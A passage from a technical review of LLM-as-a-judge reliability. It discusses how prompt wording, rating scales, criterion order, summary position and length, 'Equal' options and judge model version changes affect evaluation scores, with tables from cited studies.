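C_V can also miss a change that affects every score. If a typo made the judge score every summary exactly one point lower, the same summaries would still be grouped together and C_V would be 0. A single unusual score, however, can raise C_V considerably. Suppose a judge uses three different scores under each of four prompts, but under the fourth it also gives one summary a 1. V_p for that prompt falls by about a third, and C_V rises from 0 to about 0.16. C_V therefore needs to be reported with a count of how many scores changed and in which direction.

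### Separating the effect of wording from noise

The comparison of the four prompts did not include a second run of the original, so some of the variation may be noise between identical calls. The judges ran at temperature 0, which reduces that noise but does not always remove it. To isolate the effect of wording, a researcher has to compare how often two wordings produce the same verdict with how often one wording produces the same verdict twice.

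If p_k and q_k are the probabilities of verdict k under the two wordings, and the runs are independent, then

agreement between wordings − average agreement within a wording = −½ Σ (p_k − q_k)², summed over all verdicts k

Suppose a judge calls a summary faithful in 90% of runs under one wording of the prompt and 60% under another. Two runs with different wordings agree 58% of the time, while two runs with the same wording agree 67% of the time, averaged over the two wordings. Of the 42 percentage points of disagreement between runs with different wordings, 9 therefore come from the change in wording and 33 from random variation between runs.

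Noise can also hide the effect of wording. Suppose a judge has a 38% probability of answering "yes" for one summary, and rewording the prompt raises it to 62%. With sampling off, the rewording always changes the verdict from "no" to "yes". With sampling at temperature 1, two runs with the same wording agree only about six percentage points more often than two runs with different wordings. A judge whose verdicts often vary between runs can therefore appear less sensitive to wording than a more consistent one.

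Yes-or-no prompts that ask about unsupported claims instead of faithfulness need their labels flipped before their answers are compared with those from other prompts. If one of five prompts is reversed and its labels aren't flipped, four of the ten possible pairs of prompts mix the two directions, so a perfect judge would have a measured agreement of just 60%. Even with the labels flipped, any remaining disagreement may be due to how the judge handles negative questions, so reversal is a poor test of surface wording.

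Yes-or-no judges may look steadier than judges that use a five-point scale only because small changes do not show in their verdicts. If a judge lowers a summary's score from 5 to 4 and both scores count as a pass, its yes-or-no verdict stays the same.

### Choosing a rating scale

A new scale is a design change, so scales are compared by how useful their scores are. Stureborg and colleagues tested several scales on SummEval with a 2023 version of GPT-4. The table gives Kendall's tau between the experts' ratings and the model's single scores at temperature 0.

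| Scale | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.332 | 0.362 | 0.325 | 0.337 | 0.339 |
| 1 to 5, with "weak" or "strong" | 0.361 | 0.408 | 0.345 | 0.363 | 0.369 |
| 1 to 5, in steps of a third | 0.425 | 0.453 | 0.380 | 0.395 | 0.413 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.450 | 0.433 | 0.366 | 0.462 | 0.428 |
| 1 to 100 | 0.463 | 0.423 | 0.308 | 0.339 | 0.383 |

The ten-point scale did better than the five-point scale on every criterion, probably because it produced fewer ties. Its lead over the scale in thirds was small, and the best scale differed between criteria. The scale in thirds also did better than the "weak" and "strong" labels, although both allow the same 13 grades, so how a judge expresses its grade seems to matter as well as the number of grades.

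A scale from 1 to 100 provides less detail than its range suggests. In 64,000 scores, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly stayed between 70 and 100, rarely went below 60, and chose 90 and 95 far more often than numbers such as 92. A judge that used only the multiples of five from 70 to 100 would have seven grades. Raising the pass mark from 90 to 91 could reject a large group of summaries, even if the change was meant to be small.

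A finer rating scale also helped in an experiment by Choi and colleagues on chatbot conversations. Depending on the judge, ρ for naturalness was between 0.57 and 0.87 on a three-point scale and between 0.91 and 0.95 on a five-point scale. A seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain.

Converting old scores to a new scale is unreliable. When a 1 to 5 scale becomes a 1 to 10 scale, doubling turns a 4 into an 8, but it also turns the lowest score, 1, into a 2. Stretching the old scale so that 1 stays 1 and 5 becomes 10 turns the 4 into a 7.75. Neither formula accounts for a judge that favours certain numbers, so scoring the old summaries again is safer.

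### Scoring several criteria in one answer

Requesting coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance scores in one prompt saves three calls per summary, but each score can then influence the later ones because the judge generates them in order.

Stureborg and colleagues measured this carry-over between criteria by having GPT-4 give all four scores in one answer, with coherence first. GPT-4's coherence and consistency scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human scores, so its consistency score added almost no information beyond the coherence score. A well-organised summary with an invented fact could get a high score for coherence and then another for consistency.

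Scores on different criteria should correlate somewhat, since a poor system can write summaries that are both disorganised and wrong. Some of the excess correlation might remain even if GPT-4 scored each criterion in a separate call, because its overall assessment of a summary may affect every score. Comparing its scores with human scores cannot separate this effect from carry-over between criteria scored in the same call.

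Stureborg and colleagues tested the order of the criteria more directly by moving coherence to different places in the list and measuring how well GPT-3.5's coherence scores matched the experts'. Tau was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 when it came second, 0.359 third and 0.368 fourth. The loss is modest, but the definition of coherence was the same each time. Adding a criterion at the top of a list can therefore change the scores for every criterion below it, even if their definitions stay the same.

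Removing material that seems unnecessary from the prompt can also affect the scores. Fluency concerns only the summary's sentences, so a team might leave out the article to save money. When Stureborg and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5, tau fell from 0.237 to 0.212 for fluency and from 0.330 to 0.183 for relevance. Tau for relevance stayed above zero even though nobody can properly judge relevance without the article, presumably because the judge relied on features of the summary that tend to accompany good content.

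### When a one-point change matters

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, describe LLM Jury-on-Demand, a system that predicts which of ten judges will be most reliable for each text and averages the scores of those it selects. To test its sensitivity to the prompt, they rescored summaries for completeness with a slightly different one. About 30% of the scores changed by one point on a five-point scale.

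Li and colleagues nevertheless call the system highly robust. They checked whether each of Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores exactly matched the human score, and the result was the same under both prompts for 439 of 495 summaries. The juries selected under the two prompts shared an average of 3.5 of their four judges, and the combined scores barely changed.

These results support using the whole jury more than relying on one of its judges, and 42% of the juries lost at least one member. The check against human scores can also hide changes. If the human score is 4 and the judge's score moves from 2 to 3, the judge is wrong both times, so the summary counts as stable.

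The new prompt changed more than the wording, because it also left out the list of valid scores. This may have left the scale less well defined for some judges, so the 30% does not measure sensitivity to wording alone. Noise between calls may also account for part of it.

The effect of such a shift depends on its direction and on how the scores are used. If upward and downward moves balance, the average for a large set of summaries hardly changes, but if they are all downward, it falls by 0.3 points. That drop has little effect on a comparison of two systems under the same prompt, as long as both lose about the same amount. But if a team edits the prompt between two tests of one system, the system will appear to have become worse.

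Score changes matter more when there is a pass mark. Suppose 40% of summaries score exactly 4, the lowest passing grade, and 30% of those drop to 3. The pass rate then falls by 12 percentage points. Even if enough other summaries rose to a passing grade to keep the rate the same, different summaries would pass.

### Changing the prompt of the model under test

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Flaw or Artifact?* that judges make evaluations less sensitive to prompts. This only seems to contradict the findings above, because they varied the prompts of the models answering questions, not the wording of the judge's prompt. Seven models answered questions from six benchmarks, including science and mathematics, with 12 prompt templates for each. A judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then checked whether each answer matched the correct one.

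The older scoring methods were sensitive to changes in prompt format. On the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, the usual method compares the probabilities that a model gives to the listed options, which can miss a correct answer given in another form. With that method, the accuracy of the small model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, and the standard deviation was 28 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points with the judge. The judge also made the rankings of four open models much more stable, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

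People checked a sample of questions from all six benchmarks and confirmed that the answers were fairly stable. For 73% of the questions, the answers under all 12 templates were either all right or all wrong. A judge was not needed to detect this stability on the mathematics benchmark, where the scoring program could recognise equivalent expressions. The correlation between rankings there was 0.96 with or without a judge.

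This is good evidence that a judge can recognise the same answer in different words, but not that it would give the same verdict if its instructions changed. Comparing an answer with a known solution is also much easier than grading the relevance of a summary, which has no single correct score.

The study suggests that anyone testing a judge's prompt would do well to read some of the raw answers before drawing conclusions about the judge. If a program is set up to read the answer "4" and a new wording leads the judge to write "4 out of 5", the program may discard or misread the verdict. The judge will then seem sensitive to wording even though its grade has not changed.

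### Freezing the prompt, averaging and separating the criteria

The simplest remedy is to keep the whole prompt unchanged, including the scale and the order of the criteria. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* reports an extreme example of scores shifting, from a test of whether models followed a required output format. ChatGPT scored the same eight saved outputs under three versions of the judging set-up, and the average scores were 0, 8 and 10 out of 10. The study recommends using the same version of both the prompt and the judge throughout, and never pooling scores from different versions.

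Eight outputs are too few to estimate how common such jumps are, and checking a format differs from grading a summary. A later version may also have corrected a mistake in an earlier one. Freezing the wording keeps scores comparable but also preserves its faults, so a prompt that makes the judge too harsh will continue to do so.

More detailed instructions can make the judge less sensitive to small edits. Choi and colleagues tested this on chatbot conversations, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table shows their C_V results, averaged over five criteria.

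| Judge | Original instructions | Detailed instructions | Detailed instructions and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The detailed instructions lowered the average for all six judges, though hardly at all for Llama 4 Scout. Reasoning helped four of the six, but it raised the average for GPT-4o-mini, which is not in the table, from 0.15 to 0.33. The gains may be smaller for summaries, because the SummEval prompt already defines each criterion and lists the steps. Adding detail is a design change, so it belongs at the start of a project, before anyone freezes the prompt.

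Averaging over paraphrases treats each wording as one of many that the team could have chosen. If the effect of wording on a summary's score has a standard deviation of σ_w and the noise between runs has a standard deviation of σ_r, the typical random error with m wordings and k runs of each is

√(σ_w²/m + σ_r²/(mk))

Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 points between wordings (σ_w) and 0.6 points between runs of the same wording (σ_r). Ten runs of one wording leave a typical error of 0.44 points, because repetition does not reduce the effect of wording. Running each of ten wordings once also takes ten runs but leaves an error of 0.23 points. The calculation assumes that the wordings are all versions of the same question and that their effects are independent.

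The gain depends on σ_w, which a team has to measure for its own judge. The averages Stureborg and colleagues tested came from repeated samples of a single prompt, so they can't be used to estimate σ_w. The set of paraphrases also needs to stay fixed, since replacing some of them can change the average.

Stureborg and colleagues recommend scoring one criterion per call to prevent carry-over. Their test of criterion order suggests that this would raise tau by about 0.03 to 0.04 for a criterion that would otherwise come third or fourth, assuming a criterion scored alone does about as well as one scored first. They combined this advice with a ten-point scale, temperature 0 and no reasoning before the score. With GPT-4 Turbo, the combination matched human labels better than G-Eval did on news articles and chat dialogues. But those labels covered only one criterion, so the result does not show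 what separate calls contribute.

Scoring four criteria separately means sending the article four times, which nearly quadruples the input. If that costs too much, a team can put the criterion it cares about most at the top of the list and keep the order fixed.

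## Changing the order, layout and length of the summaries compared

A pairwise prompt with the same wording can produce different verdicts depending on which summary comes first and whether the article goes before or after the summaries. A difference in length between the summaries can also influence a judge, regardless of their content. Zarei and colleagues, who used repeated passes to measure the noise between identical calls, designed their main experiment to study order, layout and length.

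The study used 200 science articles that *The Guardian* published between July and October 2025, late enough that the models were unlikely to have trained on them. Four open models (GPT-OSS-120b, Kimi-K2, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-235B) summarized every article, which gave six pairs per article and 1,200 pairs overall. Each of the four judges compared every pair in both orders with the article placed before the summaries, and again with it placed after them. All the articles come from one section of one newspaper, so the effects could be larger or smaller on other material, such as meeting transcripts.

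### What a swap test can show

A swap test presents a judge with the same two summaries in both orders. Reversing the order cannot change which summary is better, so if the verdict changes, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. The test does not require anyone to label the summaries. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used it on chatbot answers and found that most judges favoured the first position.

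A judge that always preferred the worse summary would still pass the test.

If the judge may also answer "Equal", a pair can end in four ways. Suppose a judge compares ten pairs, calling the summaries in each pair X and Y:

| Outcome | Example: answer with X first | Example: answer with Y first | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent winner | X | X | 4 |
| Strict reversal | X | Y | 2 |
| Tie/preference disagreement | X | Equal | 1 |
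| Stable abstention | Equal | Equal | 3 |

In a strict reversal, the judge picks the same position in both orders and therefore a different summary each time. Winner coverage is the share of pairs with a consistent winner, here 40%. Total order disagreement is the share of pairs with either a strict reversal or a tie/preference disagreement, here 30%. The judge named a winner in both orders for only six pairs, and two of those were strict reversals. Zarei and colleagues call this proportion, here 33%, tie-adjusted bias.

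The test needs to measure both disagreement and coverage, because a judge that always answered "Equal" would show no disagreement but would never pick a winner.

### Longer summaries won more often

In the first round, the summarizing models wrote drafts limited to 10% of the article's word count. The longer draft won about 74% of the decided comparisons, averaged over the judges. On average, winning drafts were 13 to 14 words longer than losing ones.

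Some of the preference for longer summaries was probably justified. GLM-4.5-Air's median draft used only 23% of its word limit, and half of all pairs included a GLM summary. If a judge picks a 100-word summary over a 23-word one, the reason may be that the shorter one leaves out most of the story.

Zarei and colleagues then equalized the lengths with a method called Divide-Verify-Refine. A program counted the words in each draft. If the count was more than 10% from the target, the program reported the numbers to the model, which tried again, up to 100 times. Only four of the 800 summaries stayed outside this range. Among these summaries, the average difference in length between winner and loser fell to about one word, and the longer summary won about 57% of decided comparisons.

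A model that expands a 23-word draft also adds facts, so the drop from 74% to 57% cannot be attributed to length alone. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) separated length from added content by padding some answers and truncating others, though the material was not summaries. Three of the five judges preferred the padded answers overall, but they also judged the complete answer better than the truncated one in at least 88% of cases. A Claude model was just as good at recognising complete answers and slightly preferred the unpadded ones.

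The bias towards length also seems to depend on the task. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, some released as late as March 2026, on chatbot answers. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. In Zarei and colleagues' experiment it was about 0.25 before the lengths were equalized and 0.16 afterwards. When comparing summarizers, it is still worth equalizing lengths, or at least reporting them, because a low correlation on chatbot answers is weak evidence about summaries.

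### The position next to the article

With lengths equalized and no "Equal" option, the judges reversed their verdicts on 24% to 53% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest rate, with the article placed first. If one summary in each pair really is better, at least about 27% of its individual verdicts in that layout must be wrong, because one of the two verdicts in every reversal is wrong.

The table shows how often each judge picked the same position in both orders, in percent of pairs.

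| Judge | Article first: chose 1st twice | Article first: chose 2nd twice | Article last: chose 1st twice | Article last: chose 2nd twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7 | 17.3 | 10.2 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 40.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3 | 5.9 | 11.3 | 12.3 |

The judges favoured the summary next to the article in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout. This is the first summary when the article comes first and the second when the article comes last. The exception was GPT-4o-mini with the article first, and GPT-OSS-120b's preference with the article last was too small to mean much. Putting the article first reduced reversals for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini but greatly increased them for DeepSeek, so neither layout was best for every judge.

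Noise can also make a judge reverse its verdict, but a judge affected only by noise should pick the first position both times about as often as the second. Based on the repeated passes, noise alone would reverse the verdict on roughly 15% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and under 2% for GPT-4o-mini. Much of GPT-OSS-120b's 24% reversal rate with the article last may therefore be noise, while nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's 46% depends on the order.

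Other summary studies do not confirm that judges favour the position next to the article. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) compared SummEval summaries in both orders, with the article first and ties allowed. All three judges favoured the second position, which was farther from the article. On 794 pairs, apparently out of 1,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders, and on one pair it chose whichever came first. The counts were 273 and 27 for GPT-4o-mini and 68 and 38 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. GPT-4o-mini's preference is in line with its result in the *Guardian* experiment, where it was an exception.

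*Blind to the Human Touch* also placed the article first. Its larger judges (even these had only about 12 billion parameters) tended to favour the last summary, while its smaller ones tended to favour the first. The favoured position is hard to predict from the layout, so a team has to measure it for its own judge and prompt.

A simple model from Zhang and colleagues shows why the order matters most for closely matched summaries. Leaving ties aside, it gives the log-odds that the judge prefers X as

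2θ + 2β when X is first, and 2θ − 2β when X is second

where θ is how much better X seems to the judge and β is the pull of the first position. A large θ outweighs the pull in both orders, but a small one does not. If θ is 0.2 and β is 0.5, the judge prefers X 80% of the time when X is first and 35% when it is second. If θ is 1, the figures are 95% and 73%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the estimated β was about −2.35, so with two equally good summaries the odds would be about 110 to 1 in favour of the second. The model assumes that the pull is equally strong for every pair.

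*Blind to the Human Touch* supports this explanation, since order affected its judges more when the two summaries shared more words and phrases. Zarei and colleagues found almost no such relationship. Reversed pairs averaged 0.876 and consistent pairs 0.868 on a measure of similarity in meaning where 1 is the maximum. But all their summaries had the same length and covered the same article, and most were very similar. *Blind to the Human Touch* covered a much wider range of similarity, including summaries that models had made by lightly rephrasing the human one.

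An average can hide these reversals. Norman and colleagues measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts for the first position. On chatbot answers, this was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. By the same measure, GPT-OSS-120b's bias in the *Guardian* experiment was only 0.5 points with the article last, although it reversed 24% of its verdicts, because the reversals in each direction nearly cancelled out. The low figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often that model reverses its verdicts.

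### Judges that agree on rankings but not on pairs

When a judge picked the same winner in both orders, its preferences across pairs rarely conflicted. Zarei and colleagues looked for cycles, in which a judge prefers summary A to B, B to C, and C to A. Among triples where the judge had consistent winners for all three pairs, at most 1.7% formed a cycle, compared with 25% expected from random choices.

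However, different judges often disagreed. For this comparison, Zarei and colleagues used the prompt with an "Equal" option and combined each judge's two verdicts on a pair into one, weighted by the preference strength given with each verdict. Cohen's kappa between judges ranged from 0.29 to 0.52, even though their rankings of the four summarizers were broadly similar. Some of the disagreement concerned particular systems. GPT-4o-mini gave Qwen3-235B a win rate 13 to 16 points higher than the other judges did, while GPT-OSS-120b gave it one 10 to 15 points lower.

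When ranking systems, presenting every pair of summaries in both orders removes much of the harm from position bias, because each system gets the favoured position equally often. If the judge's preference reverses when the order is swapped, each system gets one win, which favours neither but adds no information about which is better. If a team uses only one order and one system's summaries always come first, position bias can skew the ranking.

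### An "Equal" option and written reflections

Letting the judge answer "Equal" seems an obvious remedy, because a forced choice hides ties. If a judge picks X 60% of the time, its choices may reflect a real preference in every case, or half of them may be random picks between summaries it rates equally. When Zhang and colleagues averaged each human rater's four scores for each summary in SummEval, about 15% of the resulting comparisons were exact ties.

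With the plain prompt, however, adding an "Equal" option increased total order disagreement in six of the eight combinations of judge and layout. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's strict reversals fell from 27% to 13%, but it answered "Equal" in only one order on another 26% of pairs. In the same layout, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose "Equal" for only one of 1,200 pairs, but its disagreement rose from 53% to 70% because mentioning the option changed its other answers.

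Zarei and colleagues next had the judges compare the summaries separately on informativeness, consistency, coherence and fluency. They tested this with and without "Equal", and with and without reflection. In the reflection step, the judge first analyzes each summary separately in writing, without naming a winner. It then receives the article, the summaries and both analyses, and makes the comparison.

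The table gives total order disagreement in percent, and winner coverage for the version with both remedies. The last three columns pool the four criteria.

| Judge and layout | Plain forced choice | By criterion, no remedy | By criterion, both remedies | Winner coverage with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, article first | 28.0 | 73.8 | 36.0 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, article last | 45.9 | 82.2 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
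| GPT-5-mini, article first | 27.1 | 40.3 | 18.2 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5-mini, article last | 48.6 | 49.9 | 27.8 | 13.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b, article first | 25.2 | 32.8 | 11.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120b, article last | 23.7 | 34.1 | 12.1 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article first | 53.2 | 40.3 | 18.1 | 23.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article last | 32.7 | 37.5 | 13.0 | 29.2 |

Together, the remedies cut disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with judging by criterion without them. That baseline makes the remedies look more effective, because splitting the question into criteria had itself increased disagreement in seven of the eight combinations. Compared with the plain forced choice, the full method still reduced disagreement in seven combinations, but disagreement rose from 28% to 36% for GPT-4o-mini with the article first.

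Part of the improvement may arise because the judge writes its reflections once and uses them for both orders. If it misreads the article in a reflection, it can make the same mistake in both orders, and the swap test will count the result as consistent.

### Better measurement or more abstention

With both remedies, the judges picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons. They answered "Equal" in both orders in 51% to 67%, despite an instruction to use ties sparingly. The lower disagreement is an improvement only if the summaries they called equal really were equal.

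Many ties on fluency are plausible, because about three quarters of randomly chosen SummEval pairs would tie on the experts' median score, and current models write more fluently than SummEval's systems did. In the *Guardian* experiment, the judges answered "Equal" in both orders on 59% to 98% of fluency comparisons, which lowers the pooled coverage. On informativeness, GPT-OSS-120b picked the same winner in both orders in about 65% of pairs and switched winners in about 10%, so it was still distinguishing between summaries.

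The verdicts that remain after abstention are a better test, because position should affect them less if a judge abstains on the right pairs. Tie-adjusted bias with both remedies was 7% to 21% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120b, well below their reversal rates under plain forced choice. For GPT-4o-mini it was 42% with the article first and 51% with the article last. A judge choosing at random would pick the same position twice 50% of the time, so GPT-4o-mini abstained far more often without making its remaining verdicts any more dependable.

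Consistency still can't show that the abstentions were correct. *Guardian* readers might have preferred one summary in many of the pairs that the judges called equal, and Zarei and colleagues collected no human labels to check. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that GPT-5 could often detect differences between responses it had scored equally. It had given equal scores to both responses in 3,662 pairs where one was better. When asked to compare them directly, it chose a winner in 98% of cases and was right 78.5% of the time.

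*Trust or Escalate* (2024) bases abstention on human preferences instead. It sets the confidence a judge needs so that accepted verdicts should agree with people at a chosen rate, and it passes a pair of summaries to a stronger judge when the first is not confident enough. With a target of 90% agreement on the TL;DR dataset, it decided 55.7% of the pairs. The judges are old, but this coverage figure is easier to interpret because it comes with a stated level of human agreement.

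Low coverage also makes a ranking less precise. With 200 articles and 75% coverage, a comparison of two equally good systems uses 150 decided pairs, and each system's share of wins has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. At 25% coverage, only 50 pairs remain and the standard error rises to 7 points. A team that adopts the full method may need three times as many articles to compare two similar systems with the same precision as before.

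## Replacing the judge with another model version

A team can keep its prompt and the order and length of the summaries fixed for years, but it can rarely keep the same judge that long. The provider may retire the model or change it without notice, or the team may want a newer one because it is cheaper or seems more capable. Any of these changes may give the same summaries different scores, and whether the old and new scores remain comparable depends on how the scores changed.

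### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a judge as a function that turns a text into a score:

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v)

- x is the text and v is the version of the judge.
- z(x) is a list of the judge's assessments of the text on separate criteria. For a summary these might be faithfulness, choice of content and style.
- w_v is the weight that this version gives to each criterion.
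- b_v is an offset that raises or lowers every result by the same amount.
- g_v converts the result into a score on the rating scale, and a better result always gives a higher value.

A new version of the judge can change the offset, the weights or the conversion. Zhang and Yang call these changes of origin, order and resolution. The table shows how each could affect the scores of five summaries, A to E.

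| Judge | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.4 |
| New version, origin changed | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.4 |
| New version, order changed | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3.4 |
| New version, resolution lost | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

If only the origin has changed, adding 1 to every new score restores the old ones, unless a score was already at the bottom of the scale. A sixth summary with an old score of 1 could not go any lower, so it would now tie with A, and adding 1 to both would not separate them.

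No formula that uses only the old score can reproduce the new order, because B and C both had a 3 from the old judge but now have a 2 and a 4. Nor can a formula recover the old scores from the new ones, because A and D now share a 3 but used to have a 2 and a 4. A change in how the judge weights its criteria is enough to cause this. Suppose the old judge gave B a 2 for faithfulness and a 4 for style, gave C the reverse, and weighted the two criteria equally. A new version that makes the same assessments but gives faithfulness 80% of the weight would give B a 2.4 and C a 3.6.

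When a judge loses resolution, it gives every summary the same score, so no formula can recover the differences between them. In the model, g_v always gives a better text a slightly higher value, but if all the values lie between 3.6 and 4.4, a judge that answers in whole numbers will give a 4 every time.

The average score does not reliably show which kind of change has occurred. In the table, the change of order leaves it at exactly 3.4, and the loss of resolution raises it, as a more generous judge would. More than one kind of change can also happen at once. Nobody can observe z(x) directly, so the scores show the kind of change but not which criterion gained or lost weight.

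### Three replacements on research proposals

Zhang and Yang compared three open judges with their successors, using fixed copies of the weights so that no provider could alter them. The judges scored machine-learning research proposals drawn from conference submissions. Human reviewers had already rated the submissions' soundness and listed their defects. The main comparison used 220 proposals for Qwen and Gemma and 300 for Mistral. A smaller set of 48 included 12 proposals without known defects and 12 flawed ones.

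| Measure | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the average score, in standard deviations | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Gap between sound and flawed proposals, old and new | 1.88, 3.17 | 1.00, 3.92 | 0.73, 0.24 |
| Kendall's tau between the two versions | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Tau between two runs of the same version, old and new | 0.70, 0.68 | 0.70, 0.82 | 0.34, 0.76 |
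| Pairs of proposals that the new version ties | 18% | 26% | 86% |

The new version of Qwen differed mainly in being more lenient, by about 0.3 standard deviations on both sets of proposals. It also distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones better than the old version did. The rankings differed only slightly more between versions than between two runs of the same version.

It is unclear whether the new version of Gemma is stricter or more lenient overall than the old one. It was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on the set of 48 but only 0.11 stricter on the larger set, where the 95% interval includes zero. The average is small because large shifts in opposite directions partly cancel. The new Gemma was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated highest.

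The two Gemma versions agree much less with each other than either does with itself, so many proposals changed rank. A stretched scale would also produce the pattern in the scores, and a formula could undo it, but it would not explain this low agreement. The new ranking was probably better, because the new Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, while the other five judges reached 0.29 to 0.35. Even so, its scores could not be compared with the old version's.

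The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so its scores no longer separated most proposals from one another. It failed only at turning its assessment into a number. Faulty software and careless reading were not the cause, since every answer was readable, the rationales discussed the particular proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked only for a list of defects, the new version distinguished sound from flawed proposals better than the old one. Reading a few rationales would not have revealed the problem.

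Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning partly corrected the scores. The share of the 48 proposals that received the most common score fell from about 90% to between 50% and 73%, depending on the temperature. On a set of code-review tasks, the same version distinguished good work from bad normally. The failure therefore depended on the combination of version, prompt and task, and a model that works well in one evaluation may still fail in another.

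Zhang and Yang also report that 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed when the new version of Mistral replaced the old one. That figure is fragile, because a second analysis in their study found a turnover of about 34%. Since 86% of pairs were tied, the selection depends largely on how a program breaks ties.

Two replacements of hosted models also suggest that the direction of the change in strictness is unpredictable. GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the 220 proposals. On the smaller set, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than V4 Flash, though both are from the same generation, with Pro the stronger model and Flash the cheaper one. Five replacements are too few to estimate how often each kind of change occurs, but they refute the common assumption that newer judges are always stricter.

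### Giving both versions the same facts

A newer model might score a proposal differently because it has usually learned more about the subject. If that were the only reason, the two versions should agree when given the same information. To test this, Zhang and Yang had a third model extract about six neutral facts from each proposal and added them to both versions' prompts.

The gap between the versions of Qwen and Gemma shrank by 0.06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance, and the results rule out an effect of 0.14 or more. A list of general statements about the research field, with nothing about the proposal itself, reduced the gap at least as much. Any effect therefore seems to come from having a list in the prompt, whatever the list contains.

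Lists of the defects found by reviewers narrowed the gap for Qwen. But Zhang and Yang found no effect when they repeated the test with Mistral, using a plan they had fixed beforehand.

The measurement model suggests why extra facts would not be enough. They could change the assessments, z(x), but two versions that assess a text identically will still score it differently if their weights, offset or conversion differ. A comparison of rationales supports this only in part. Among the proposals whose score changed by at least one point, another model judged that both versions had made substantially the same assessment in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. In the rest, the versions had usually identified different defects in the same text. No person checked these classifications, so the percentages are rough.

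The experiment has a narrower scope than its conclusion suggests. The neutral facts touched on only about 5% of the defects reviewers had identified, and the lists of defects touched on 29%, so evidence chosen by an expert might still bring two versions closer together. With summaries, though, both versions already have the source in the prompt, so a missing fact is less likely to explain a difference in their scores.

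### Five replacements on student essays

In the largest of these studies of severity, *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve judges grade 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each judge graded every essay three times on five criteria, for a total between 0 and 1,000. The human scores came from websites where students submit practice essays for correction. Eleven of the judges also graded 1,400 English essays. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

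The twelve judges ranked the Portuguese essays about equally well, but their severity differed widely. Their Pearson correlations with the human scores all lie between 0.47 and 0.56. Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 below it, a range of 219 points. If those differences applied evenly, an essay with a human score of 600 would get 630 from Llama and 411 from Claude. A team choosing between the two by correlation would see hardly any difference, because their correlations are 0.50 and 0.53.

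Human graders with the same training give average scores that are much closer together than the judges' averages. On the English essays, the two human raters' averages differed by about 1% of the score range, while the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it.

The twelve judges included five pairs of an older and a newer model. The table shows how the average score on the Portuguese essays changed between versions and how well each version agreed with the human scores. Weighted kappa is a form of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

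| Replacement | Shift in score (points of 1,000) | Weighted kappa, old and new | Correlation, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.32, 0.36 | 0.51, 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.36, 0.25 | 0.51, 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.36, 0.35 | 0.55, 0.56 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18, 0.33 | 0.47, 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38, 0.38 | 0.50, 0.53 |

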